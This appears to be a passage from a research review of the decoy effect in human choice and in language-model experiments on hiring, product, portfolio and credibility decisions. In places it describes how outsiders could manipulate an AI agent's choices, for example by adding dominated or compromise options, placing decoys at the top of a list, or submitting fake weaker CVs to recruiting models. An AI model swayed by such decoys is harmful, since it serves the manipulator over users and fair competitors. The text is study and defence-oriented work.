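A rise in the target's share breaks regularity, which Luce had described in 1977 as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had contradicted. The result also contradicted the similarity hypothesis, which predicts that a new product takes share disproportionately from the products it resembles. The decoys mostly resembled the target, yet they increased its share. Huber and colleagues suggest that earlier experiments missed this because their menus contained no dominated options. An ordinary new option attracts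 buyers of its own, which can hide any distortion it causes among the others, but the decoys attracted only about 2% of choices.

The four placements also test two of the procedures in the previous section. If people rescaled quality to its range on the menu, the $1.80 beer with a score of 30 should have worked better than the one with a score of 40, but it didn't. If they counted wins, the third decoy should have worked best, because it is the only one the target beats on both attributes. It did somewhat worse than the first two, although the difference was not statistically significant.

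Two weeks later, 93 of the students chose again with the decoys removed. The target's share was 56% with the decoy and 53% without it, a log-odds shift of only 0.20 nats. Of the 109 choices that switched between target and competitor, 69 were consistent with the decoy effect and 40 went the other way, so much of the switching was noise. Huber and colleagues attributed the smaller effect to students repeating their earlier answers. Comparing separate groups avoids that problem, but it can't show which individuals changed their minds.

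### Reasons and compromises

Itamar Simonson, a marketing researcher, proposed in 1989 that people pick the option they can most easily justify. Kato, Hashimoto and Hoshino (2024) summarise the idea in *Empirical Validation of the Attraction Effect Using Randomized Field Experiments*, saying that a decoy makes the target's advantages more obvious and so gives people a reason to choose it. Being better than the decoy is a weak reason to prefer the target to the competitor, but people have no similar reason to choose the competitor.

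Simonson applied the same reasoning to the compromise effect, in which people tend to choose a middle option. Suppose somebody adds a transcription tool that is more accurate than Precise but takes twelve minutes. Precise is now neither the slowest nor the least accurate tool, which makes it easy to defend. No other tool dominates the new one, so a filter that removes dominated options would keep it. Huber and colleagues had imagined a similar case in a clothes shop, where a $150 jacket sells badly beside a $100 one until the owner displays a third at $250.

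Much of the evidence that Kato and colleagues review shows larger decoy effects in people who rely on intuition. In 2024 the economists Crosetto and Gaudeul reported that the effect declines as people revise a quick first choice. If people were mainly looking for reasons, we might instead expect more thought to strengthen the effect. Perhaps the decoy supplies a reason that people find less convincing once they examine it.

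### Positions that help and positions that hurt

In 2020 Dumbalska and colleagues mapped the influence of the third option across many positions, whereas most earlier work had tested a few classic ones. *A map of decoy influence in multialternative economic choice*, a thesis version of the work, describes a large group of people choosing between goods that varied in price and quality, with their choices affecting what they actually received. One principle reproduced the whole map, namely that rivals push an option's perceived value on each attribute away from their own. On this account, the attraction, similarity and compromise effects are special cases of one process.

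A simplified calculation shows how this can help or hurt. Option A scores 30 and 70 on two attributes, and option B scores 70 and 30. Suppose the perceived value of a score x is 1/(1 + exp(−(x − d)/10)), where d is the third option's score on the same attribute. This S-shaped curve exaggerates differences between scores close to d and shrinks differences between scores far from it on the same side.

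With a third option at 20 and 60, just below A on both, A's perceived values add up to 1.46 and B's to 1.04. If the third option moves to 40 and 80, just above A on both, A's total drops to 0.54 and B's to 0.96. The third option is equally similar to A in both cases, but in the second it makes A look worse. The reversal requires adding an option that is better than A, and a seller who can truthfully offer one may prefer to sell it.

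### The replication dispute

By 2014 the decoy effect was commonly taught in marketing courses. Farmer (2016) lists reports of it in choices between gambles and between consumer products, in perceptual judgements, and in animals and slime mould. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, accepted that it appears when every attribute is a number but doubted that it appears in many other cases.

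Their most informative studies kept the options the same and changed how people saw one attribute. Two studies of gambles showed the chance of winning as either a percentage or the shaded part of a wheel. A third showed a television's picture quality as either a rating or a sample image. The log-odds shifts below were calculated from the published counts.

| Choice | Format | Target without decoy | Target with decoy | Log-odds shift |
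|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambles, first study | Numbers | 14% | 28% | 0.87 |
| | Wheel | 24% | 26% | 0.12 |
| Gambles, second study | Numbers | 21% | 37% | 0.77 |
| | Wheel | 34% | 35% | 0.03 |
| Televisions | Numbers | 33% | 57% | 1.00 |
| | Images | 53% | 35% | −0.73 |

The drop with television images was only marginally significant and did not recur in a much larger online study. Attempts to bring numbers back gave mixed results. Asking people to estimate the wheel's odds before choosing did not restore the decoy effect, but asking them to rate the pictures first restored a small one, from 34% to 41%.

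Across all their studies, Frederick and colleagues found a significant attraction effect in four of the five where every attribute was given only as a number, and in two of the five where a picture or description accompanied the numbers. In the other 27 studies, at least one attribute had no number. None of these showed an attraction effect, and one showed a significant *repulsion effect*, in which the decoy reduces the target's share.

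Nineteen of those 27 used everyday products such as fruit, popcorn, jelly beans and hotel rooms. Averaged across the nineteen, the target lost 5.9 points and the decoy took 6.2, so the competitor's share hardly changed, which is roughly what a similarity effect would produce. This also suggests that some of the decoys were not dominated for everybody. Jalapeño popcorn, for example, is worse than butter popcorn only for people who don't like jalapeños. The bottled water study fits this explanation less well. Adding "Duck Fart Spring Water" cut the target's share from 70% to 52%, although only 2% of people chose the new brand. Frederick and colleagues suggest that a bad product can taint the products it resembles. Banerjee, Hayes and colleagues have since taken up this possibility in *Factors that promote the repulsion effect in preferential choice*.

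Frederick and colleagues also failed to reproduce the best-known example of a decoy, a magazine that offered a print-only subscription at the same price as print and web together. In the original classroom study of 59 MBA students, adding the print-only option raised the share choosing the combined subscription from 43% to 72%. When Frederick's team showed the same menus to picnickers in Boston, the share went from 26% to 23%.

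Yang and Lynn published a second challenge in the same journal issue. *More Evidence Challenging the Robustness and Usefulness of the Attraction Effect* (2014) reports 91 attempts to produce the effect, 11 of which gave reliable results. In Kato and colleagues' breakdown of these attempts, the effect appeared in 24% of the 37 purely numeric scenarios and in 4% of those with pictures or verbal descriptions.

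Huber, Payne and Puto replied that the effect was never supposed to appear everywhere. In a passage quoted by Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016), they argued that a decoy does little when people already clearly prefer the target or the competitor, and more when prior preferences are weak. This is reasonable, and they had already warned in their 1982 paper that people might not notice dominance on more complicated menus. But their reply is also a large concession to the critics, because a shop can't count on its customers having weak preferences and noticing the relevant comparison.

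Later experiments suggest that the split between numbers and pictures is too simple. In *The neural correlates of the decoy effect in decisions*, Hu and Yu showed gambles as pie charts and found a clear effect. With decoys present, their 16 participants chose the target 57.3% of the time and the competitor 40.8%, which is 0.34 nats from even odds. *The Attraction Effect in Information Visualization* (2016), from the data graphics research group Aviz, reports good evidence for the effect with scatterplots in two of three experiments. *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) distinguishes visual attributes that differ in amount from those that differ in kind. Rath, Srinivasan and Srivastava ran four further experiments in *The Attraction Effect in Perceptual Decision-Making* and attributed the inconsistent results with visual stimuli to whether the target really dominated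 the decoy while the competitor did not.

The decoy effect probably depends on whether people can see that one option has less of something than another. A column of numbers and some charts make that easy, but a photograph of a hotel room usually doesn't.

### Buyers spending their own money

Shop customers have more at stake than students filling in a questionnaire, and may look less closely at the options they reject. Kato and colleagues tested a decoy on pixivFANBOX, a Japanese service where fans pay creators a monthly subscription. A creator with plans at 300 and 500 yen might add one at 1,000 yen with the same rewards as the 500-yen plan. The researchers could not add plans themselves, so they emailed a random group of creators to encourage them to add a decoy.

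Only 4.4% of the creators who got the email added a decoy plan, compared with 0.9% of those who didn't get it. To estimate what a decoy does for a creator who adds one because of the email, the analysis in effect divides the difference in outcomes between the groups by that gap of 3.5 percentage points. This also multiplies any chance difference between the groups by nearly 30.

Kato and colleagues misread their estimate when they report that decoys raised sales by about 5.7% for creators in the middle half of the sales range. The outcome is the natural logarithm of sales, so a coefficient of 5.75 means that a decoy multiplied sales by more than 300. Also, a decoy effect should move existing buyers towards the more expensive plan, but the rise came from extra supporters, not from a higher average payment.

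A separate analysis tests for that movement using the average price that new customers paid for the two original plans. It finds a rise only in the middle sales group, and that rise is barely significant at the 5% level. The estimate implies that the average price almost quadrupled, but with plans at 300 and 500 yen, even moving every buyer from the cheaper plan to the more expensive one would raise it by only 67%. Random assignment is the right method for this question, but so few creators responded that the experiment gives very little information about the size of the decoy effect. The 1,000-yen plan also may not be dominated for a fan who wants to give an artist more money.

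The best evidence on the size of the decoy effect comes from supermarket wine purchases. Devine, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *How decoy options ferment choice biases in real-world consumer decision-making*, analysed 3.6 million purchases by about 755,000 customers of a British chain. They took pairs of popular wines in which one was cheaper and the other had better ratings on Vivino, a wine-rating app. They then compared menus on which one wine of the pair was both cheaper and better rated than the average of the other wines available.

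The cheaper wine's log-odds of being chosen over the better-rated wine rose by 0.08 nats when it held that position, and the better-rated wine gained 0.04 nats when it did. Starting from an even split, these are shifts of about two percentage points and one percentage point. The effect almost disappeared among customers who bought wine often.

Devine and colleagues had to infer each menu from what other customers bought in the same shop on the same day. Their menus therefore leave out any wine that nobody bought, which would be the purest decoy. Nobody assigned wines to shops at random, so menus with different wines may have come with different customers. The analysis also counts only purchases of the two wines in each pair. Castillo points out that researchers use "attraction effect" both for violations of regularity and for a second kind of inconsistency. The wine figures give only odds,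 so they cannot show a violation of regularity.

### Conditions that matter for software agents

The decoy effect in people was largest when menus described the options in numbers, and an agent that picks tools or products often works from such a menu. Listings give prices, error rates and response times as numbers, which the agent can compare side by side. A human shopper might never notice that Lag is slower and less accurate than Swift, but an agent can see this from the two listings.

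The size of the effect also depends on how evenly matched the target and the competitor are. A log-odds shift of 0.4 nats raises a target's chance of being chosen from 50% to 60%, but from 95% to only about 97%. An outsider who wants to sell Swift would therefore gain most on requests where the agent has little reason to prefer either tool. The user also loses least on those requests, provided the two tools are about equally good for that user and don't just seem so to the agent.

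When a group splits 50/50 between two options, everyone may be undecided, or half the group may firmly prefer each option. A decoy should do much less in the second case. Huber and colleagues could not easily tell these cases apart, because students who answer the same question twice may remember their first answer. An experimenter can give a language model the same menu hundreds of times, without the model remembering its earlier answers, and measure how undecided it is before adding the decoy.

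## Decoy experiments on language models

Since 2023, several research teams have given language models menus like the ones Huber and colleagues gave their students. Some widely used models reacted to decoys, and the results give some idea of when. But they are weak evidence about how today's agents behave, because newer models have replaced nearly all of those tested.

### Prices and quality ratings

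*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2023) had models choose between frying pans, phones, cars and properties, each with a price and a quality rating. Some menus had two options, and others added a decoy that cost more than the target, had a lower quality rating, or both. The researchers tried every order of the options. Their score is the target's share of choices with the decoy minus its share without it, so a positive score means the target's share rose when the decoy was added, which violates regularity.

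They wanted to compare models before and after *instruction tuning*. A *base model* has only learned to continue text. Instruction tuning trains it further on requests paired with good answers, and some developers then add reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. The table shows the percentage-point change in the target's share, separately for cases where the target was the more expensive of the two original options and cases where it was the cheaper one.

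| Model | Training | More expensive target | Cheaper target |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 DaVinci | Base | −15 | −17 |
| DaVinci-002 | Instruction-tuned | −13 | −8 |
| DaVinci-003 | Instruction-tuned, RLHF | −2 | +8 |
| T5 | Base | +2 | −15 |
| Flan-T5 | Instruction-tuned | −18 | +20 |
| Mistral 7B | Base | +3 | −5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | +24 | −3 |
| GPT-4 | Instruction-tuned, RLHF | +38 | +5 |

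GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose, so its figures come from prompts that began with an example of an unrelated choice, such as one between a white shirt and a black one.

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces or amplifies biases. Their evidence is good for the two other biases they tested, but the decoy results are mixed. Only three of the eight scores for the tuned versions of GPT-3, T5 and Mistral show a significant gain for the target, and two of those gains were significant only for some products. GPT-4 shows the largest effect in the table, at 38 points, but its gain for cheaper targets was not significant.

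Only a score above zero is evidence of a decoy effect. DaVinci, which scored −15 and −17, picked the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Over all possible orders, a model that always picks the last option chooses the target on half of the two-option menus and a third of the three-option menus, which gives a score of −17. A rise from there to zero may only mean that the tuned model has started to read the options and reject the decoy, which is an improvement.

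Flan-T5's −18 has a different explanation. Without a decoy, the model chose the more expensive target nearly every time. With a still more expensive decoy on the menu, it sometimes chose that dominated option instead.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as recruiters

Valkanova and Yordanov (2024) ran a more careful test in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*. They told GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 to act as an experienced and fair recruiter. They named a job and two qualifications, stated that the two were equally important, and required a valid work permit. They then listed candidates labelled with letters, and the model had to reply with only one letter.

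The six jobs were full-stack developer, welder, mechanical engineer, social psychologist, house cleaner and nurse. For four of them, both qualifications were years of experience. For the engineer and the psychologist, one of the two qualifications was a degree.

| Candidate | Nurse: clinical decisions / patient care | Mechanical engineer: degree / design software |
|---|---|---|
| Target | 3 years / 6 years | PhD / 3 years |
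| Competitor | 6 years / 3 years | Bachelor's / 6 years |
| Decoy | 2 years / 5 years | Master's / 2 years |

Both models had strong position biases, so Valkanova and Yordanov averaged the results over all six orders of the three candidates. They read GPT-3.5's probability for each letter directly. GPT-4's probabilities weren't available, so they sampled 100 answers for each order, or 600 in total.

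Adding the decoy made GPT-3.5 more likely to hire the target for each of the six jobs, and GPT-4 more likely to do so for five. It had no significant effect on GPT-4's choice of mechanical engineer. The increases violate regularity. The average increase was larger for GPT-4, the more capable model.

Averaging over orders prevents a position bias from favouring the target directly, but the bias may still contribute to the decoy effect. Suppose a model starts with the first candidate on the list and moves on only to someone who is better on both qualifications. With two candidates, it picks whoever comes first, so it picks the target half the time. When the decoy is added, it picks the target if either the target or the decoy comes first, because the target is better than the decoy on both qualifications. The target's share rises to two thirds, although the model never picks a dominated candidate.

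One of GPT-4's results fits this pattern. With the decoy for the nursing job listed first, the competitor second and the target last, adding the decoy raised the target's chance of being chosen from almost 0 to almost 1. A single case doesn't establish the mechanism. But if the mechanism is common, a decoy will work best at the top of the list, and a platform that controls the order will have more influence than someone who can only add options.

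### Moving the decoy around

The researchers next gave the added candidate every combination of experience, from one to eight years, and education, from a certificate to a postdoc. With both models, a candidate whom only the target dominated usually helped the target, and one whom only the competitor dominated helped the competitor. A candidate whom both dominated made little difference.

When both qualifications were measured in years, the decoy worked best if it was worse than the target on both. When one was a degree, the decoy worked best if it had the same degree as the target but less experience. Giving the decoy a PhD was enough to produce a clear effect when GPT-4 chose a mechanical engineer, so the earlier exception was due to the decoy's badly chosen qualifications, not to immunity. GPT-4 also reacted to a wider range of added candidates than GPT-3.5.

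Some of the added candidates were *phantom decoys*, which are better than the target but unavailable, in this case because they had no work permit. People who see a phantom decoy often choose the target as the next best option, and both models tended to do the same, though less consistently than with ordinary decoys. This is a little surprising on the contrast account of Dumbalska and colleagues, in which a third option slightly better than the target makes the target look worse. Perhaps an option affects the comparison differently when it is unavailable.

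An agent could encounter phantom decoys, such as sold-out products or offline tools. There may be no option on the menu that dominates them, so a filter for dominated options could leave them in. A filter for unavailable options would remove them.

GPT-4 also showed the compromise effect. Adding a candidate with one year of one qualification and eight of the other made the target the middle option, and GPT-4 became more likely to choose the target. When the added candidate was the most balanced of the three, it drew choices away from the target instead. GPT-3.5 did this less. An outsider could therefore have steered GPT-4 toward the target by adding a candidate that no other candidate dominated.

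Even irrelevant similarities between candidates affected GPT-3.5's choices. Valkanova and Yordanov replaced "their" with "his" or "her" in the candidates' descriptions, giving the target and the competitor opposite genders. The decoy helped the target significantly more when the two shared a pronoun. In two of the six jobs, a male decoy reduced the chances of a female target who was better qualified than he was. GPT-4 showed no significant difference on average, but its results varied widely across jobs.

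### An explicit warning and a second CV

Valkanova and Yordanov also tried warning the models. They explained ordinary and phantom decoys and gave an example about hiring an interpreter. They then advised the model to choose its criteria before looking at the options, compare candidates in pairs, ignore any candidate that another dominated, and take its time.

The warning did not significantly change the average effect in either model. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for some jobs, including house cleaner and social psychologist, and slightly increased it for the others. Four descriptions of the recruiter's role, from one short sentence to a long paragraph about fairness, made no significant difference either.

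The test used only six jobs, so it could have missed a moderate benefit. The models also had to answer with a single letter, so they couldn't write out a comparison of pairs before choosing. The result is good evidence that describing the decoy effect doesn't reliably protect a model that must answer at once, but much weaker evidence about a model that can work through the comparison first.

Valkanova and Yordanov point out that if recruiters' models react to decoys, applicants have a reason to submit two CVs, a real one and a weaker fake one. If many applicants did this, recruiters would have more applications to read, and the average quality would be lower.

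Unlike a fake CV, an applicant's old CV can be an honest decoy. If it stays on file next to the current CV, the current one probably dominates it, having the same jobs and some later ones. A competitor with different strengths may not dominate the old CV. In that case the applicant benefits from the decoy, perhaps without intending to.

We don't know whether this would work outside the experiment. Real CVs contain many qualifications that are hard to compare, and the human studies suggest that decoys have less effect when dominance is hard to see. An employer can also prevent the trick from working by merging files that belong to the same person.

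### Tests with doubtful decoys

Two later studies are less informative because their decoys were often not dominated. *Investigating the Impact of LLM Personality on Cognitive Bias Manifestation* (He and Liu, 2025) used several kinds of decision, including choosing a phone. The target had more memory than the competitor but a shorter battery life, and each cost $800 or $900. The decoy had as much memory as the target and supposedly an even shorter battery life, but its price could be $600. Many sensible buyers would accept a weaker battery to save $200 or $300.

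Adding the decoy raised the target's share by 4 percentage points for GPT-4o, 13 for Llama 3 70B and 10 for Llama 3 8B, but lowered it by 39 points for GPT-4o-mini. He and Liu suggest that the negative scores may come from overcorrection. A simpler possibility is that GPT-4o-mini often bought the cheap phone. The score is consistent with both explanations because it doesn't show which options the model chose instead of the target.

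He and Liu were mainly interested in personality, but their most useful result for agents is that instructions given before the menu can strengthen the decoy effect. When they told GPT-4o to be conscientious, the target's gain rose from 4 points to 23. Developers routinely give agents such descriptions, and testing a model without them would miss their influence.

*A Study of Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models in Decision-Making Scenarios* (2026) reports a significant decoy effect in GPT-4o-mini. The study used 50 sets of products and subscriptions modelled on the well-known magazine example. In one set, the competitor was an online subscription for $59, the target was print and online for $135, and the decoy was print alone for $121. The model could also choose none of them.

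| | Competitor | Target | Decoy or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without decoy | 26 | 24 | 0 |
| With decoy | 20 | 23 | 7 |

The target's share fell from 24 choices in 50 to 23. The study tested whether the whole pattern of choices changed, and it did, mostly because seven choices moved to the decoy or to "none". Among the choices that still went to the target or the competitor, the odds shifted towards the target by 0.22 nats. With so few choices, a shift of that size could easily be chance (p is about 0.6).

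The decoys in that study were also about 10% cheaper than the targets, so a reader who only wanted the print edition could reasonably choose a decoy. The competitor always came first and the target second, although in another test in the same study the model picked the first of two products 68 times out of 100. These problems make the result closer to a null finding than to a confirmation.

### Advice and ratings

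In *A Study of Context Effect in Large Language Models*, Xie, Huang and Busemeyer (2025) tested several GPT models for four effects of an added option: similarity, attraction, repulsion and compromise. They found all four, although the positions at which an added option helped or hurt differed somewhat from those in people. The context also affected the models' suggestions and lists of pros and cons. A decoy might therefore influence people who take a model's advice but make the choice themselves, as users often do. The one-page abstract gives no effect sizes, so it is hard to tell how much this matters.

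Liu and He (2024), in *The Decoy Dilemma in Online Medical Information Evaluation*, asked nine models to rate the credibility of articles about COVID-19 treatments on a five-point scale. Each model saw three articles at a time. One was correct, and another, the target, contained misinformation. The third was either a decoy, which was a more obviously false article on the same subject, or a randomly chosen article. If decoys affect ratings, models should rate the target as more credible when it appears with the decoy.

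In some runs, Liu and He presented each set of three articles as a fresh request. In others, the model rated four sets in a row with its earlier ratings visible. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating of the target, first with the random article and then with the decoy.

| Topic | Fresh request | Session of four |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure drugs | 3.06 → 3.14 | 3.02 → 3.51 |
| Hydroxychloroquine | 3.29 → 3.44 | 2.88 → 3.27 |
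| Monoclonal antibodies | 3.26 → 3.54 | 3.29 → 3.62 |

In sessions, GPT-4o's rating of the misinformation rose significantly on all three topics. With fresh requests, its rating rose significantly only for monoclonal antibodies, and none of the nine models showed a decoy effect on more than one topic. Agents usually keep a record of what they have read and decided, so tests that start afresh each time may underestimate how strongly they react to decoys.

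Other models were less consistent. In sessions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rating of the target rose on two topics and fell on the third. With fresh requests, GPT-3.5's rating fell on all three topics, by 0.4 to 0.7 points. Liu and He also tested 540 people and found no significant change overall on any topic, though some subgroups changed significantly on one topic each. They conclude that models are more prone to the effect than people are.

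That conclusion may be too strong. Liu and He never showed the target misinformation and the correct article without a third article. GPT-4o found the random articles moderately credible, so they may have made the misinformation look worse. If so, removing them would have raised its rating even if the decoy did nothing. Liu and He also ran every prompt 45 times, which gives a precise estimate for these articles but can't show whether the effect would appear with others. Because the models rated the articles rather than choosing one, the study can't test regularity.

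### Tuning and imitation as causes

The newest models named in these studies came out in mid-2024. No published experiment appears to have tested a truthful, dominated decoy on any current frontier model, or on any model that reasons at length before answering. Whether the older results apply to such models depends partly on what caused the results.

Itzhak and colleagues' results give some support to the idea that tuning causes the decoy effect. None of their three base models showed a significant gain for the target, whereas tuned models sometimes did. But a decoy can only influence a model that compares the options, and DaVinci seems to have hardly taken their contents into account. Tuning might therefore create the effect or only make models competent enough to show it.

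The comparison between the DaVinci models is also weak because OpenAI didn't disclose everything that changed between versions. Flan-T5 and Mistral Instruct allow a cleaner comparison with their base models. After tuning, a decoy helped cheaper targets in Flan-T5 but more expensive ones in Mistral. If tuning made models generally favour any option that dominates another, both kinds of target should have gained in each model.

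Imitation is another possible cause. Language models learn from human-written text, including reports of people's choices and many textbook accounts of the decoy effect. *Mimicry Without Understanding* (Yechiam and Tarabeih, 2026) tested how readily GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 copy choices described in text, but its experiments covered other biases, not decoys.

In one experiment, Yechiam and Tarabeih invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, and told the models that the two had equal value. They also told the models that people preferred, for example, 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas and 28 Tenits to 26 Tanas. Anyone who wants more money would choose the same way, so these choices are no evidence that people like Tenits better. Both models nevertheless favoured Tenits when choosing between a sure amount and a lottery, and did so about as much as when they were told of a real preference, such as one for 11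 Tenits over 12 Tanas.

The tendency weakened when copying lowered the expected payoff. In the version with a real preference, about 38% of runs copied the crowd when doing so did not lower the expected payoff, compared with 17% when it halved it.

Another experiment tested how GPT-4o responds to research on loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains. GPT-4o normally gave losses about 9% more weight. After it read the abstract of a paper that reported strong loss aversion in people, the figure rose to 79%, even though the paper presents loss aversion as a bias. With a paper that reported almost no loss aversion, the figure was about 4%. Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy when models read it.

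Their prompt, however, told the models to answer using only the information provided, so a model that behaved like the people in the paper may have been following that instruction. All of these experiments also put the human choices in the prompt, so they don't show that similar reports in the training data have the same effect.

Imitation alone does not easily explain why decoys produced no gain in the base models, which had read much the same human text as the tuned models. It is more plausible that models absorb the pattern from text and tuning brings it out. Copying could also help explain why Valkanova and Yordanov's warning failed, because the warning included a worked example of a biased recruiter choosing the target. Nobody seems to have tested this, but an easy test would be to compare that warning with one that only gives the advice.

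### Scale and reasoning

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, give reasons to doubt that larger models, or models that think before answering, ignore irrelevant features of a choice. They tested 12 models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. A sentence before each choice presented the purchase as either a pleasure or a practical matter, for example by saying that the shopper was paying with a gift card or from a checking account.

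These cues were not decoys, because the menu always had two options and neither dominated the other. Still, the models were on average more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after a pleasure cue as after a practical one.

Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to the cues. Among the four Qwen 3 models, the two largest were less sensitive than the two smallest, but in the Gemma 3 family, the 27-billion-parameter model was about three times as sensitive as the 4-billion-parameter one. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the two leading commercial models in the study, were more sensitive on average than the largest Qwen 3 model. When Sun and colleagues switched on the Qwen models' thinking mode, which makes the models reason before answering, sensitivity fell in none of the four and rose significantly in two.

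Reacting to such a cue can be reasonable, though. A shopper who mentions wanting a treat has revealed something about what to buy, and a more capable model may be better at noticing it. A dominated option that an outsider adds gives no information about the user, so sensitivity to decoys could shrink with scale even if sensitivity to cues does not.

The cues had the largest effect when the model was close to undecided without them. This finding is more likely to carry over, because decoys also seem to influence people most when they are close to undecided.

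*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) also compares answers with and without reasoning, this time to see how the setting a model works in affects its choices between countries. For Llama 3.3 70B, the setting made a significant difference in 41 of 60 comparisons without reasoning and in 22 with it. Yet the differences tended to be larger with reasoning, which also made the model's answers noisier. Counting only the significant results would have made reasoning seem to solve much of the problem.

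Other evidence is more favourable to reasoning. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that models from several families obeyed the axioms of expected utility theory more often when they reasoned first. With thinking switched on, a small Qwen 3 model chose between gambles almost exactly according to their expected value. One of the axioms, independence, requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefers it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with a third. This is a different condition from IIA, and none of the axioms concerns adding an option to the menu.

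Still, the result suggests when reasoning would protect an agent. A model that calculates expected value correctly gives each option a value that doesn't depend on the other options, so a decoy can't change its choice. The user in the transcription example gave no formula for weighing accuracy against speed, so a model that reasons about them has to invent one. It might settle on a fixed trade-off, but it might instead count how many comparisons each option wins, and then adding Lag would help Swift.

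Even a clear formula may not stop a decoy from affecting the choice when the options are evenly matched. In the hiring test, the target and the competitor for the nursing job each had nine years of experience, and the prompt gave both kinds of experience equal weight. A model that added up the years correctly would find a tie but still have to choose someone. If it then chose the target for being clearly better than the third candidate, the decoy, the decoy would have determined the result even though the calculation was correct. The employer would be no worse off, but the competitor would miss out on the job because of the decoy.

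## Tests of whether added options change a model's odds

Counting a model's choices over a few trials can miss the effect of an added option. Suppose a model picks Precise over Swift 99% of the time, and 95% of the time once Lag is on the list. The odds of Swift have risen more than fivefold, but a researcher who asks only a few times will probably see no difference. Estimating the probabilities allows a direct test of IIA, which is to check whether the odds between two options stay the same when a third is added. Some models report a probability for every option, and researchers can estimate probabilities for the others by asking many times.

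### Measuring a shift in the odds

If a model satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), adding an option to the menu does not change its log-odds of choosing one original option over another. But position bias or chance can produce a measured shift even if the added option has no effect.

Researchers correct for position bias by reversing the order of the options and comparing the results. Suppose a model favors whichever tool is listed first by 1 nat and otherwise prefers Swift to Precise by 0.4 nats. The log-odds of the first tool over the second are then 1.4 with Swift first and 0.6 with Precise first. Half the difference is 0.4, the preference for Swift without the position bonus. Longer menus require averaging over more orders, since even three options can appear in six. The correction is exact only if the bonus is the same in every order.

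Chance matters because many models give slightly different answers to identical requests. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, ran every menu twice and calculated

shift² − (r₂² + r₃²)/2,

where r₂ and r₃ are the differences between the two runs of the two-option menu and of the three-option menu. A measured shift contains one random error from each menu. The difference between two runs of the same menu contains two such errors, so half its square is, on average, what one error adds to the squared shift. Averaging the result over many items and taking the square root gives the typical size of the real shift, whatever its direction.

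The odds between two options can shift without either option gaining share. Suppose Swift has a share p on a two-option menu, and an added option then gets a share m. Swift's share rises only if the log-odds shift towards it by more than ln((1 − p)/(1 − p − m)). If Swift starts at 50% and the added option gets 25%, the threshold is 0.69 nats, exactly the shift in the earlier example of a near-copy of Precise. If the added option gets only 1%, the threshold falls to 0.02 nats. So when a model hardly ever chooses the added option, almost any violation of IIA also violates regularity.

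*Measuring the Machine* (2026) gives language models questions from the World Values Survey. In its illustration, a model asked how important family is might give 75% to "very important" and 15% to "not very important". When "not at all important" is added to the list, the figures might become 84% and 7%, although the added answer itself gets very little. The log odds between the first two answers shift by 0.88 nats, and the leading answer gains nine points. These figures illustrate a pattern that appeared repeatedly and are not a measured average.

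### Portfolios and a third option that both others dominate

The broadest test of IIA on language models comes from *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, by the economists Buchanan and Foster (2026). They had twelve models choose between investment portfolios, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures risk. One menu offered a 5% return with a 10% standard deviation, or a 12% return with a 20% standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first. For the seven models with public weights, the researchers read each letter's score directly. For OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, they estimated probabilities from repeated answers, 50 per three-option menu.

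When one of two portfolios had both a higher return and a lower risk, all twelve models gave it the higher probability every time, after correction for order, so they could recognise dominance. The test of IIA then added a third portfolio worse than the other two.

Buchanan and Foster score each comparison as 2/(1 + exp|D|), where D is the log-odds shift. A score of 1 means the odds didn't move. The third column below shows the size of the shift, calculated from the score as |D| = ln(2/score − 1). The fourth column divides this by Buchanan and Foster's estimate of how many nats one percentage point of expected return is worth to the model. The last column comes from a separate test with two identical portfolios, where 1 means the model treated both letters equally.

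| Model | IIA score | Shift in nats | Shift in points of return | Identical portfolios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.122 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o | 0.301 | 1.7 | 4.5 | 0.009 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.322 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.001 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.327 | 1.6 | 6.5 | 0.797 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.498 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 0.072 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.503 | 1.1 | 3.8 | 0.000 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.586 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.008 |
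| Qwen 3 8B | 0.644 | 0.7 | 2.4 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.763 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.269 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.802 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.000 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.824 | 0.4 | 3.6 | 0.088 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.920 | 0.2 | 4.2 | 0.836 |

A shift of 1.7 nats, as in GPT-4o, multiplies or divides the odds by more than five. The conversion is approximate because the published scores are averages over many menus. If a model ignored the third portfolio on half its menus and shifted by 3 nats on the rest, its average score would be 0.55. That score converts to about 1 nat, but the true average shift is 1.5. Averaging always makes the converted figure too low, so for the models with public weights the third column is a lower bound on the average shift.

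For the sampled models, chance instead lowers the score, so even a model that obeyed IIA perfectly would score below 1. Log-odds estimated from 50 evenly split answers have a standard error of about 0.28 nats, which rises to 0.47 if the answers split 45 to 5. This doesn't affect the highest and lowest scores in the table, because both come from models whose scores the researchers read directly. Both models also roughly kept their positions under two other wordings of the question. Gemma 4 scored between 0.12 and 0.28, and Llama 3.1 8B scored between 0.84 and 0.92.

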